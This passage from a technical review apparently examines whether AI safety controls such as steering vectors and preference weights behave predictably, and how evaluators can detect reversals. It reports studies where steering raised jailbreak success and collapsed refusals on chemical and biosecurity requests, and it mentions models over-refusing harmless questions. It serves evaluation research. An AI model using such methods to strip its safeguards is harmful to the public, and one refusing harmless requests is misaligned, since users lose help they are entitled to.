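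The peak also varied with the behaviour and the data. Misalignment behaviours, including deception and manipulation, peaked lower and faded sooner than personas such as a pirate, while a few formatting habits kept improving as steering got stronger. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples did best at low multipliers, while those built from more examples kept improving at higher ones. A developer who rebuilds a vector from new data should repeat the sweep, because the old safe range may no longer apply.

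### Vectors that change safety by accident

None of the 12 concepts in the Taimeskhanov experiments is refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) measured safety directly. It tested seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 on six chat models and recorded attack success on 100 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with two simple attack wordings (jailbreaks). The nine vectors targeted traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, not safety.

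Steering raised attack success by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50, compared with no steering. The shifts were typically under 15 points on plain requests and much larger under jailbreaks. A trait's name was a poor guide to the effect of steering towards it. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised attack success, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems lowered it.

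Li and colleagues trace the effect to each vector's overlap with the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. They measure the overlap by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. They then compare it with how fast attack success (ASR) changes along the sweep:

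$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}(1.5) - \mathrm{ASR}(-1.5)}{3}$$

On plain requests, the overlap explained between 61% and 92% of the variation in slope, depending on the model. Vectors that pointed towards refusal lowered attack success, and those that pointed away raised it. In a comparison of two vectors on Qwen models, the one aligned with refusal sharply increased over-refusal of harmless requests, and the one opposed to it reduced it.

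The slope is good evidence of the overall direction in which a vector moves safety, but not of monotonicity, because it uses only the two end multipliers. Suppose one vector gives attack success rates of 30, 28, 25, 20, 15, 12 and 9% across the seven multipliers, and another gives 30, 12, 8, 20, 35, 22 and 9%. Both have a slope of −7 points per unit. Attack success falls at every step with the first vector, but more than quadruples between −0.5 and 0.5 with the second. An evaluator has to look at the full curves to find such reversals.

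### Removing the harmful component

Li and colleagues subtracted the part of the vector that overlaps with the refusal direction, which should repair the damage if the overlap causes it. This typically cut the average shift in attack success by only 15% to 25%. On Qwen 14B under one jailbreak, for example, the shift fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

Two of the same researchers then found a better component to remove. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn a direction $r$ of length 1 and subtract the part of the vector that lies along it:

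$$v^* = v - (r \cdot v)\,r$$

They choose $r$ to make refusal words as likely as possible on harmful prompts, provided the vector keeps its intended effect and does not make refusals more likely on harmless prompts. The table shows attack success at a multiplier of 1, averaged over three steered traits and seven test conditions (plain requests and six kinds of attack).

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
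|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept about 88% of the original vectors' intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly exceeded it on the other two models. They slightly increased over-refusal, causing up to 4.2 points more refusals than the originals on borderline harmless prompts. The correction also held well beyond the multipliers used to learn it. Li and Kasneci trained at ±0.5, or ±0.25 for Qwen2.5-14B, and tested up to ±1.5, where attack success never exceeded the unsteered rate by more than 4.6 points.

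Their sweep also shows how little an end-to-end slope can reveal. Under one kind of attack, the original vectors changed the attack success of Llama-3.1-8B by the following amounts, relative to no steering:

| Multiplier | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in points | +19.0 | +2.8 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +13.8 |

The model is much less safe at both ends of the range than in the middle, so the slope between the two ends, only −1.7 points per unit, greatly understates the effect of steering on safety. These figures are averages over three traits, so they don't prove that any single vector's effect reverses direction. One vector might reduce safety at negative multipliers and another at positive ones, even if each vector's effect is monotone.

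### The smallest multiplier that works

Another way to summarise a sweep is to report where the effect starts. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, do this for the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into a large dictionary of directions, or features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each feature $f$, they look for the smallest multiplier that raises the refusal rate $B$ by at least 10 points:

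$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

They test nine values, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20, on 100 safety-related prompts. Before computing the refusal rate, they discard completions that have fewer than five tokens, repeat a token more than 15 times in a row, or are extremely improbable under the unsteered model. At layer 20, this filter removes about 24% of completions.

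On Gemma-2-2B at that layer, 88 of 100 features reached the threshold, nearly all at a multiplier of 2, 3 or 5. At layer 36 of the larger Gemma-2-9B, 54 of 100 did. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need a smaller multiplier, probably because steering along one feature also steers along its neighbours. This correlation could help a developer decide which features to try first.

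The smallest effective multiplier, $\alpha^*$, is useful to an operator who wants to intervene as lightly as possible, but it doesn't show what happens at higher settings. Suppose one feature gives refusal rates of 40, 41, 46, 52, 60 and 70% at multipliers of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, and another gives 40, 41, 46, 52, 44 and 30%. Both have an $\alpha^*$ of 3, but increasing the multiplier from 3 to 5 raises the refusal rate by eight points with the first feature and lowers it by eight with the second. $\alpha^*$ is also only as precise as the grid of multipliers, since a value of 5 means that the rate crossed the threshold somewhere between 3 and 5.

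Results at the highest steering strengths need particular care because an apparent reversal there could come from the scoring. Khan and colleagues count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". When they checked this method against an independent judge on 160 completions, it found only 46 of the 80 refusals. Agreement with the judge was 78% overall but fell to 60% at a multiplier of 10 and 50% at 20, where much of the output was repetition. How discarded completions are treated can also change the shape of the curve.

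### What an average hides

Even a complete and accurate sweep can mislead if it reports only one average per setting, because different kinds of harm can respond very differently to the same intervention. In *PALETTE*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) studied how to relax refusals for authorised professionals in one field and keep them everywhere else. One method they compared, conditional steering, pushes against refusal only when a prompt resembles the permitted field. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with cybersecurity as the permitted field.

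| Type of request | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (permitted) | 98% | 4% |
| Chemical security | 96% | 2% |
| Biosecurity | 93% | 12% |
| General harmful requests | 99% | 72% |

An evaluator who looked only at the general requests would have seen a moderate loss of safety and missed the near-total loss on chemistry. Tan and colleagues' own method, which trains a small add-on to one layer, kept the refusal rate at 85% or more outside the permitted field.

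These rates come from a single configuration, so they don't show whether one category can get worse at a strength where the others keep improving. An average could easily hide this. With five categories of equal size, if a step up in strength improves four by 5 points each and worsens the other by 10, the overall rate still rises by 2 points.

Stronger steering can also make a model refuse some harmful requests less often, even when its average refusal rate rises. Suppose a step up in strength raises the refusal rate from 55% to 75% on 80 of 100 harmful requests and lowers it from 80% to 50% on the other 20. The average rises from 60% to 70%, but an attacker who finds one of those 20 requests is now more likely to succeed with it.

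The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues rules this out, because its steering vector changes the token scores by the same amount on every prompt. In a real network, the later layers combine the shifted activations with everything else in the prompt, so the same push can have opposite effects. For a small multiplier, the change in a prompt's refusal score is roughly

$$\alpha\; g(x) \cdot v$$

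where $g(x)$ is the gradient of that prompt's score, the direction in which it rises fastest. With the vector (2, −1), a prompt whose gradient is (1, 0.5) gains $1.5\alpha$, and a prompt whose gradient is (0.2, 1) loses $0.6\alpha$. The vector is an average over many texts, and nothing guarantees that it suits each prompt. Entire concepts can misbehave in this way too. Bas and Novak describe earlier work in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector produced the opposite of the intended effect.

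The multiplier at which safety peaks can also differ between prompts. Even in the simplified model, the multiplier at which a token's probability starts to fall depends on the context, which is why Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting the strength to each prompt. If all prompts share one multiplier, raising it from 2 to 3 might push some past their peak while others are still improving. An evaluator can check for this by recording each prompt's results at every setting and counting how many prompts got worse, but needs repeated samples to distinguish a real decline from chance.

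### Steering that passes the standard checks

The choice of test requests matters as much as the choice of average. Some developers steer in the other direction, to reduce over-refusal. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested five ways of doing this on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They left out sparse-autoencoder features, partly because a 2024 study by Anthropic researchers had found that feature steering can degrade a model's abilities. In their main comparison, all five methods included an explicit safeguard to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

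Goyal and Daumé found that steering can look safe on the usual checks and still make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a difference-of-means vector raised the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions it answered from 84% to 92%. Its safety score on standard harmful requests fell only from 97% to 93%, and its general knowledge and mathematics scores didn't change significantly. But when they added jailbreak prompts to the harmful requests, steering lowered the safety score from 55% to 27%. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points.

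Adding a jailbreak to a harmful request moves its activations much closer to those of harmless requests. This may explain why a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking questions also makes it more willing to answer harmful ones disguised by a jailbreak.

The usual way of choosing a multiplier doesn't guard against this. Goyal and Daumé tried five strengths from 0.5 to 4 and kept the one with the largest gap between compliance on harmless questions and compliance on plain harmful ones. They didn't consider jailbreaks in that choice, so the strength that scored best could still leave the model badly exposed to them. They report robustness only at the chosen strength, so we can't tell whether it declines steadily as the multiplier rises or drops suddenly at some point. An evaluator would have to test jailbroken requests at every multiplier to find out.

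## Do models trained on preference weights follow the weights they are given?

A trained model usually shifts its behaviour towards the objective with the larger weight. But performance on some objectives barely changes as their weights increase, and on a few it gets worse. The scores that researchers usually report can miss both problems. For language models, published safety results show the overall direction of the effect but rarely its size at each setting.

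### How a model learns to read the weights

In each training cycle, the software draws random preference weights and writes them into the prompt, the model responds, and the training algorithm makes similar responses more or less likely depending on the response's weighted reward.

In the earlier example, a response rated 2 for harmlessness and −1 for helpfulness earned a reward of 1.4 at a harmlessness weight of 0.8 and −0.1 at 0.3. If that response is a refusal, an answer with the two ratings swapped earns −0.4 and 1.1. Because the request is the same in both cases, the model can earn the higher reward each time only by using the weights.

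This cycle never compares responses at neighbouring settings. The model gets a reward for a response at 70% and, perhaps in another batch, for one at 80%, but no penalty if the response at 70% is safer. Any steady increase in safety as the setting rises has to come from the rewards and from what the model has learned about percentages.

When Lee and colleagues gave their percentage prompts to a model without this training, its responses barely changed. They also trained models on one pair of objectives and tested them on another, for example by swapping a prefix about harmlessness and helpfulness for one about humour and helpfulness. These models' rewards spanned a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's, which suggests that they had learned a fairly general habit of acting on stated weights.

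Training can also fail to make a model follow the preference weights it is given. Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO, an earlier method that learns only from which of two responses has the higher weighted score. With their 7-billion-parameter model, the rewards stayed close together whatever the weights. They attribute this to their set-up rather than the method, because its inventors reported a wide spread with a larger model. A flat response curve is monotone, so a test that checked only for reversals would pass a control that has no effect.

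### Which weights to train on

The standard aim is to maximise the average weighted reward over the distribution $p$ from which the weights are drawn:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

Here $J_w$ is the average weighted reward at weights $w$. Averaging $J_w over draws can hide poor performance in one region. Suppose 10% of draws fall in a region where the model performs poorly, and an update lowers $J_w$ by 0.2 there but raises it by 0.2 everywhere else. The average over all draws still rises by 0.16, so training favours the update.

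For $p$, developers often use a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per objective. With two objectives, equal parameters below 1 favour the extremes, and equal parameters above 1 favour even splits:

| Parameters | Harmlessness weight above 0.9 | Harmlessness weight between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 20% of draws | 13% of draws |
| (1, 1) | 10% | 20% |
| (5, 5) | 0.1% | 47% |

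Lee and colleagues trained models with all three distributions. For harmlessness against helpfulness, (5, 5) gave the best trade-offs, although the model almost never saw an extreme weight during training. For humour against helpfulness, (5, 5) was the worst of the three, and the model covered only a small part of the possible range. They argue that the hard regions depend on the objectives and shift as the model improves, so a developer can't choose a good distribution in advance.

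Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. It starts at (1, 1), and before each update of the model it changes each parameter $\alpha_i$ by

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}$$

where $g_i$ estimates how much the average reward would rise if $\alpha_i$ increased, and $\eta$ is a step size, usually 0.1. If $g_i$ is 2, the parameter shrinks by 18%. The draws therefore drift towards weights at which the model earns little. For this purpose MAESTRO replaces raw scores with a smoothed ranking within the batch, so that an objective with large numbers can't dominate.

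On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful requests, Lee and colleagues compared methods by their lowest weighted reward across eleven settings. MAESTRO scored 0.76, and the best alternative scored 0.41. Training MAESTRO took about 9 GPU-hours, compared with 102 for training eleven separate models, one for each setting.

A low reward doesn't necessarily mean that a model is failing to follow its weights. Even a perfect model usually gets a lower reward at an even split than at the extremes, because no response is best on both objectives. A model can also get a respectable reward at a harmlessness weight of 0.6 while being less harmless there than at 0.5, and nothing in particular would lead MAESTRO to correct this.

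### Agents that ignore their weights can score well

The clearest evidence on whether standard scores show that agents follow their preference weights comes from games. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained agents to play Tetris, Snake and a simplified battle-arena game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's bases. Each game had three objectives. One kind of agent received the preference weights as input. A second kind was trained on a single reward and a third on randomly weighted rewards, but neither was shown the weights. For each game, the researchers trained 30 agents of each kind, kept the best of each kind, and tested it at 30 evenly spaced combinations of weights.

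A score that measures control should single out the agent that can see the weights. Two popular scores did not do so reliably. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that the agent's results match or beat, so it rewards results that are both good and varied. Expected utility takes many weight combinations, finds the best result for each among everything the agent produced, and averages:

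$$\mathrm{EU} = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{v}\; w \cdot v\Big]$$

The maximum runs over results $v$ from every setting, so an agent gets credit in expected utility for the right result even if it produced that result at the wrong setting.

In the battle game, the ordinary agent scored 1.33 on hypervolume and 2.31 on expected utility, while the controllable agent, which could see the weights, scored 0.37 and 1.69. The ordinary agent also scored slightly higher on both measures in Snake. The controllable agent scored higher on both only in Tetris. Its results had wider gaps between them in all three games, as measured by sparsity, but wide gaps don't show that the results match the weights.

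De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose checking each objective with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the 30 tests by the objective's weight and again by its return (the total reward, with later rewards counting for less), then correlate the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Game | Objective | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
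| Tetris | Clear several lines at once | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Drop pieces quickly | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotate pieces | 0.70 |
| Snake | Avoid collisions | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eat food | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eat other snakes' remains | −0.66 |
| Battle arena | Gain experience | 0.74 |
| Battle arena | Avoid dying | 0.52 |
| Battle arena | Destroy towers | 0.06 |

The Tetris agent followed all three weights fairly well. The Snake agent followed the collision weight almost perfectly, but it tended to earn less from remains as the weight on remains rose. The researchers suspect a problem with the reward design there. They suggest that weak or negative correlations could come from the rewards, the training process or limits in the game. For some objectives, raising the weight above a certain point had no further effect.

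The sizes of the rewards make this plausible. Eating remains gives a reward of 0.01, eating food gives 0.1, and a collision gives −1. With weights of 0.5 on remains and 0.1 on collisions, one collision therefore still cancels the reward from eating remains 20 times. In the battle game, a tower gives 4.53 and a death gives −1, so even a small weight on towers may be enough to make the agent pursue them, and a larger weight may change little.

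A correlation below 1 doesn't prove that training failed. With three objectives, even a perfect agent can score lower on one objective as its weight rises if the ratio between the other two weights also changes, as it does across these 30 combinations. The table also describes only one selected agent per game, and another training run might have produced a different pattern.

The agents can adjust when the weights change mid-game. In one game of Tetris, the researchers switched the weights from an even split between dropping and clearing to rotation alone. After a short lag, which the researchers attribute to its memory of earlier moves, the agent rotated pieces much more often. A language model might show a similar lag if an operator changed the setting mid-conversation, since its earlier replies would still be in the prompt.

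### What the published sweeps of language models can reveal

Lee and colleagues varied the harmlessness weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but they plotted harmlessness against helpfulness rather than against the weight. Their printed replies to the hunting question don't show how harmlessness changes at each step either, only that the answer becomes a refusal somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0.

They summarise each sweep with hypervolume and three other scores. The inner product is the weighted reward averaged over the tested settings. The minimum scalarised return is the weighted reward at the worst setting, and the preference gap is the difference between the best and worst settings. A made-up example with five settings shows what these scores can miss. Each cell gives the harmlessness reward, then the helpfulness reward.

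| Harmlessness weight | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| 0.25 | 2, 4 | 3.5, 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 0.75 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |

Control A is monotone. With control B, harmlessness falls from 3.5 to 3 as its weight rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Yet B does at least as well on every one of the four scores:

| Score | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, measured from (0, 0) | 15 | 18.25 |
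| Inner product | 4.0 | 4.15 |
| Minimum scalarised return | 3 | 3 |
| Preference gap (smaller is better) | 2 | 2 |
| Spearman correlation of weight and harmlessness | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Hypervolume ignores dominated points, so B's result at 0.5 doesn't lower its score. The inner product counts that result, but a better one at another weight can offset it. Lee and colleagues warn that the preference gap can be small because a model ignores its weights. Of these scores, only the rank correlation shows the reversal, and Lee and colleagues don't report one between weight and harmlessness. A plot of both rewards would also show the reversal here, because B's result at 0.5 would appear as a dominated point.

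Lee and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, trading off the quality of a summary against its faithfulness to the post. Many of the settings were dominated, which is a sign of reversals unless the differences are noise. They explain that the two reward models score responses nearly independently, which leaves little to trade off. When they used a different reward model for summary quality, the results at all settings collapsed onto a single point. If the weights hardly change the rewards, chance can easily put neighbouring settings in the wrong order.

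Harmlessness and helpfulness conflict much more. In the starting model's responses, the rank correlation between the two rewards was about −0.65 on both dialogue datasets. MAESTRO's training includes the kind of penalty that can cause a reversal even in a perfectly trained model, but the negative correlation makes such a reversal unlikely for most requests in these datasets.

#### A rank measure that can miss a falling safety score

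He and colleagues do report a rank measure, and their claim of a clear monotonic relationship rests partly on it. They use Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of settings in the right order, minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. For harmlessness against helpfulness, their method scored a perfect 1.00. But with two objectives they don't rank the settings by harmlessness. They rank them by an angle,

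$$\frac{\pi}{2} - \arctan\!\left(\frac{H+2}{S+2}\right)$$

where $S$ and $H$ are the harmlessness and helpfulness rewards. This measures the balance between the two rewards, not the level of either. If both fall and helpfulness falls further, the angle still moves towards harmlessness. Control B above would score 1.00. So would the worked case from the theory section in which safety falls over the whole range.

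A low score on this measure is still informative. He et al. add a term to the usual weighted-sum training objective that penalises the model when its rewards stray too far from the stated weights. With this term, a Qwen2.5-7B model scored 0.96, with one of 55 pairs of settings in the wrong order. Without it, the score dropped to 0.56, or 12 wrong pairs. Training on the penalty term alone gave 0.02, so the model needed both parts. In theory, the balance should shift steadily towards harmlessness even when harmlessness itself falls, so the 12 wrong pairs probably reflect imperfect training or noise.

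Another test used weights the model hadn't seen in training, all between trained ones. The paper's method scored 1.00 on each of four random groups, while the earlier Rewards-in-Context method, which writes target reward scores into the prompt, scored between 0.6 and 1.0. This is encouraging evidence about intermediate weights, though only about the balance between objectives.

Their experiment with three objectives gives a more direct measure, because it compares each weight with its own reward over 11 combinations. Tau was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness. The harmlessness reward therefore mostly rose with its weight, and some of the exceptions may come from changes in the mix of the other two weights.

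The paper and its appendices contain no table or curve of harmlessness against its weight. The plots of one reward against the other label each point with its weight, so readers can look for reversals by eye. But they would need a table with error margins to tell whether a small drop was real.

#### When a different scorer reverses the curve

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues rescored each method's existing responses with reward models that had not been used in training. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that includes many innocent questions, both scores, including the one for harmlessness, got worse as the harmlessness weight increased through the upper half of its range. This happened with every method they tested, including separate models trained for individual settings.

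The cause was over-refusal. At high harmlessness weights, the models refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training had rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them. The models had followed their weights, but the training reward model's measure of harmlessness was flawed. The problem didn't arise on BeaverTails, where refusing is usually right.

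An evaluator who scores harmful and innocent requests together can mistake a loss of helpfulness for a loss of safety, so it would be wrong to read this as a rise in dangerous answers. If the evaluator scored the two kinds of request separately, the same models' safe-response and over-refusal rates might both keep rising.

### The strength of the response and its side effects

A control that moves in the right direction at every step can still be too weak to be useful, or can disturb other behaviour. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems in simulated humanoid robots that learned to walk while following weights on five aspects of style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The researchers raised one weight at a time from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 even steps and divided the remainder equally among the other four.

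They compute the average slope of each objective's score along the sweep. The response is the slope for the objective whose weight is changing, and the disturbance is the average size of the other four slopes. Selectivity is the response divided by the disturbance. For example, suppose the arm-swing score rises by 0.40 over the sweep while the other four scores change by 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 in either direction. Dividing by the sweep's range of 0.9 gives a response of 0.44 and a disturbance of 0.11, so the selectivity is 4.

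With evenly spaced settings, everything between the two ends cancels out of the average slope:

$$\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M-1}\frac{J(\alpha_{i+1})-J(\alpha_i)}{\alpha_{i+1}-\alpha_i} \;=\; \frac{J(\alpha_M)-J(\alpha_1)}{\alpha_M-\alpha_1}$$

Here $J(\alpha_i)$ is the score at the $i$th of $M$ settings. The response can therefore be large even if the score dips deeply in the middle, as can the end-to-end slopes that researchers have used for steering vectors. Huang and colleagues also report rank accuracy, which does use the middle settings. It is the share of pairs of settings in which the higher weight gives the higher score. Random ordering would give about 0.5. The made-up safety curve at the start of this report has two reversals and still scores 0.89.

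They compared four ways of training, which differ in when they combine the objectives. The earliest combines the rewards into one number before the algorithm estimates which actions were good. Another makes a separate estimate for each objective and then combines the estimates. The other two combine the objectives when the algorithm computes the update, and one of them first removes the parts of each objective's update that conflict with the other objectives' updates.

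| Point at which the objectives merge | Response | Disturbance | Selectivity | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.85 |
| Judgements of actions | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 0.81 |
| Update, by weighted sum | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 0.79 |
| Update, with conflicts removed | 0.233 | 0.114 | 2.07 | 0.80 |

Merging early doubled the response but more than doubled the disturbance. In a second simulator, the responses were almost equal, at about 0.5, and rank accuracy was above 0.92 for all three methods tested. Early merging again caused the most disturbance. MAESTRO merges judgements of actions, so a language model trained that way might also show a smaller response with less disturbance, though nobody has shown that the pattern carries over from robots to text.

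The averages hide how little the models respond to the smoothness weight. With the three later methods, rank accuracy for smoothness was only 0.53 to 0.61 and the response was close to zero, while the same models reached 0.98 for foot clearance. A language model could likewise respond well to its humour weight and hardly at all to its harmlessness weight, and still have a respectable average over objectives.

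#### Language models change more than the prompt requests

Side effects also occur in language models that take instructions in ordinary words. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts to be, for instance, slightly more formal or much harder to read. Simple formulas scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The main test had 2,048 requests, each naming three of the four attributes.

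The researchers split each error into miscalibration and side effects. Suppose a text scores 0.4 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty at 0.7 and formality unchanged. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both. Difficulty rose by 0.2 instead of the requested 0.3, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. Formality also rose by 0.2, out of a total movement of $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2} = 0.28$, so the side effect is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71.

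That is close to the typical result, since the median side effect for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.72. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for the 70-billion-parameter version, but size did little to reduce side effects. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, date from spring 2025, so newer models may do better.

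Miscalibration includes both too much and too little change, so these medians don't show that models usually overshoot. In a simpler test with two attributes, the 8-billion-parameter model returned the original text unchanged for 13% of requests, so it undershot at least some of the time.

Side effects followed familiar associations between text attributes. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for harder texts without mentioning formality, it tended to make them more formal too. The error was 0.54 for requests that went against this association, such as harder but less formal, and 0.40 for requests that went with it. A safety prompt that asks for safer but no less detailed answers may have the same problem, because a model may associate caution with saying less.

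More elaborate prompts improved calibration but left large side effects. Sampling many responses and keeping the best one helped, but required a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model directly on the two-attribute task, with the distance from the target as a penalty. Its average error fell from 0.30 to 0.12, and it stopped copying the original text. Its average side effect barely changed, from 0.15 to 0.16, but the earlier figure makes the untrained model look better than it was, because text returned unchanged has no side effects.

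## Which settings should an evaluator test?

A sweep tests only some settings, so it can miss a reversal that falls between two of them. Published sweeps differ widely in how far apart their settings are. Most of the sweeps in the table below come from studies discussed above. Two more come from *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model that takes preference weights as input and adjusts the token probabilities of a larger, unchanged model. The study swept the preference weights once with two objectives and once with three.

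| Sweep | Settings | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7 multipliers, −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5 | A dip between, say, 0.5 and 1 |
| Khan and colleagues | 9 multipliers: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 | Anything between 10 and 20, which is half the range |
| Xie and colleagues, two objectives | 11 weights, 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | A dip narrower than 0.1 |
| Xie and colleagues, three objectives | 36 combinations, 30 of which leave out at least one objective | Blends of all three with one weight below 0.2 |
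| De las Heras Molins and colleagues | 30 evenly spaced combinations of three weights | The cause of a fall, since the mix of the other weights also varies |
| Huang and colleagues, for their summary scores | 50 random combinations of weights | Extreme weights |

The random draws in the last row come from the distribution used in training, a Dirichlet with all parameters at 0.5. With five objectives, only 0.4% of draws give a particular objective a weight above 0.9, so 50 draws have an 18% chance of including at least one such draw.

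An evaluator whose test settings are too far apart can miss a place where a score moves the wrong way. Xie and colleagues report scores for one prompt under PARM, an earlier method. When the harmlessness weight rose from 0 to 0.1, the harmlessness score fell and the helpfulness score rose. An evaluator testing at intervals of 0.2 would have skipped the 0.1 setting. Xie and colleagues attribute the result to the way PARM entangles the features of different objectives, but with a single prompt it could also be chance.

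For a multiplier, the evaluator also has to choose the range. Khan and colleagues used the same nine values everywhere. These were too high for layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, where the text collapsed over much of the range, and too low for layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, where nearly half the features hadn't reached the target effect by a multiplier of 20. It helps to run a small pilot first, as Li and colleagues did when they tried multipliers of −1, 0 and 1 at every layer, on harmless prompts, to find the layers where steering worked.

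### Fitting a simple curve

Response surface methodology is a standard statistical approach to experiments in which every run costs money. George Box and K. B. Wilson introduced it in 1951 to find the best operating conditions for chemical processes from few runs. The experimenter tests a handful of settings, fits a simple equation to the results and checks the fit. If the fit is poor, the experimenter adds settings and tries a more flexible equation.

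The minimum number of settings depends on the equation the evaluator fits to the responses. According to *Response surface designs*, part of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, a straight line needs two settings, a quadratic (one bend) three and a cubic (two bends) four. An evaluator who starts with a straight line can look for curvature by adding a setting halfway between the ends, where a straight line would give the average of the two end responses.

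In the made-up response curve from the opening section, the safe-response rate was 52% at a setting of 0.2, 55% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.8. If the curve were straight, the rate at 0.5 would be 70%, the average of the other two. With 400 separate prompts per setting, the standard error of that 15-point gap is about 3 points, so the curve is clearly not straight. But the three rates still rise in order. Testing a centre point can therefore reveal curvature but miss a reversal, in this case the drop from 61% at 0.4 to 55% at 0.5.

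A lack-of-fit test compares the distance between the fitted curve and the measured rates with the variation among repeated runs at the same setting, known as pure error. The test therefore needs repeated runs and more settings than the equation has coefficients. The textbook *RSM Simplified* recommends at least four runs at the centre setting if the experimenter repeats no other setting.

A quadratic fitted to the four trained settings of the made-up curve, where the rates were 52, 61, 70 and 88%, comes within 1.4 points of each rate but predicts 65% at 0.5, which is ten points too high. If the evaluator then tests 0.5 and refits, the new curve misses by 6 points there and by 5 points at 0.4, about twice the standard error at 400 responses per setting. A lack-of-fit test could not detect the problem until the evaluator tested a setting where it occurred.

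The same methods extend to several controls at once, such as a safety prompt combined with a steering vector. With four controls, a full grid with three levels of each has 81 combinations, although a quadratic in four variables has only 15 coefficients. Box and Wilson's central composite design uses 25 combinations, consisting of the corners of the region, its centre and two points along each axis. The rsm package, described in *Response-Surface Methods in R, Using rsm*, generates such designs and runs the lack-of-fit test.

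NIST advises that it is "highly unusual" for an industrial process to need more than a quadratic model, provided the experimenter chooses the range and units well. There is less reason to expect a quadratic to be enough for safety controls, because steering can have little effect at first, then raise refusals steeply, then destroy the text. A quadratic can't fit all three stages. Response surface methods are still good for describing the broad shape of a curve and choosing a range for closer testing.

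### The cost of an optimal design

An evaluator who trusts a quadratic can ask which settings estimate it most precisely. A common criterion is D-optimality, which makes the joint confidence region for the coefficients as small as possible. Rescale the settings to run from −1 to 1 and call them $u$. For a design that is symmetric around zero, the quantity to maximise is

$$D = m_2\,(m_4 - m_2^2)$$

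where $m_2$ and $m_4$ are the averages of $u^2$ and $u^4$ over all the responses. Since $u$ lies between −1 and 1, $m_4$ can't exceed $m_2$, so $D$ is at most $m_2^2(1-m_2)$. This peaks at 4/27, when $m_2 = 2/3$. To reach it, $u^4$ must equal $u^2$ at every tested setting, which is true only of −1, 0 and 1. The best design therefore puts a third of the responses at each end, a third in the middle and none anywhere else.

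This leaves nothing with which to check the quadratic. Three coefficients can always match three rates exactly, whatever the true curve does in between, and more responses at the same three settings only make the match more precise. For the made-up curve, the D-optimal settings between 0.2 and 0.8 are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the quadratic through them is

$$55 + 18u + 15u^2$$

The predicted curve has a minimum of about 50% at a setting of 0.32, so it predicts a reversal between 0.2 and 0.32. It predicts 51% at 0.4, where the true rate is 61%, and it rises from 0.4 to 0.5, where the true curve falls. An evaluator who relied on it would report a reversal in the wrong place and miss the real one.

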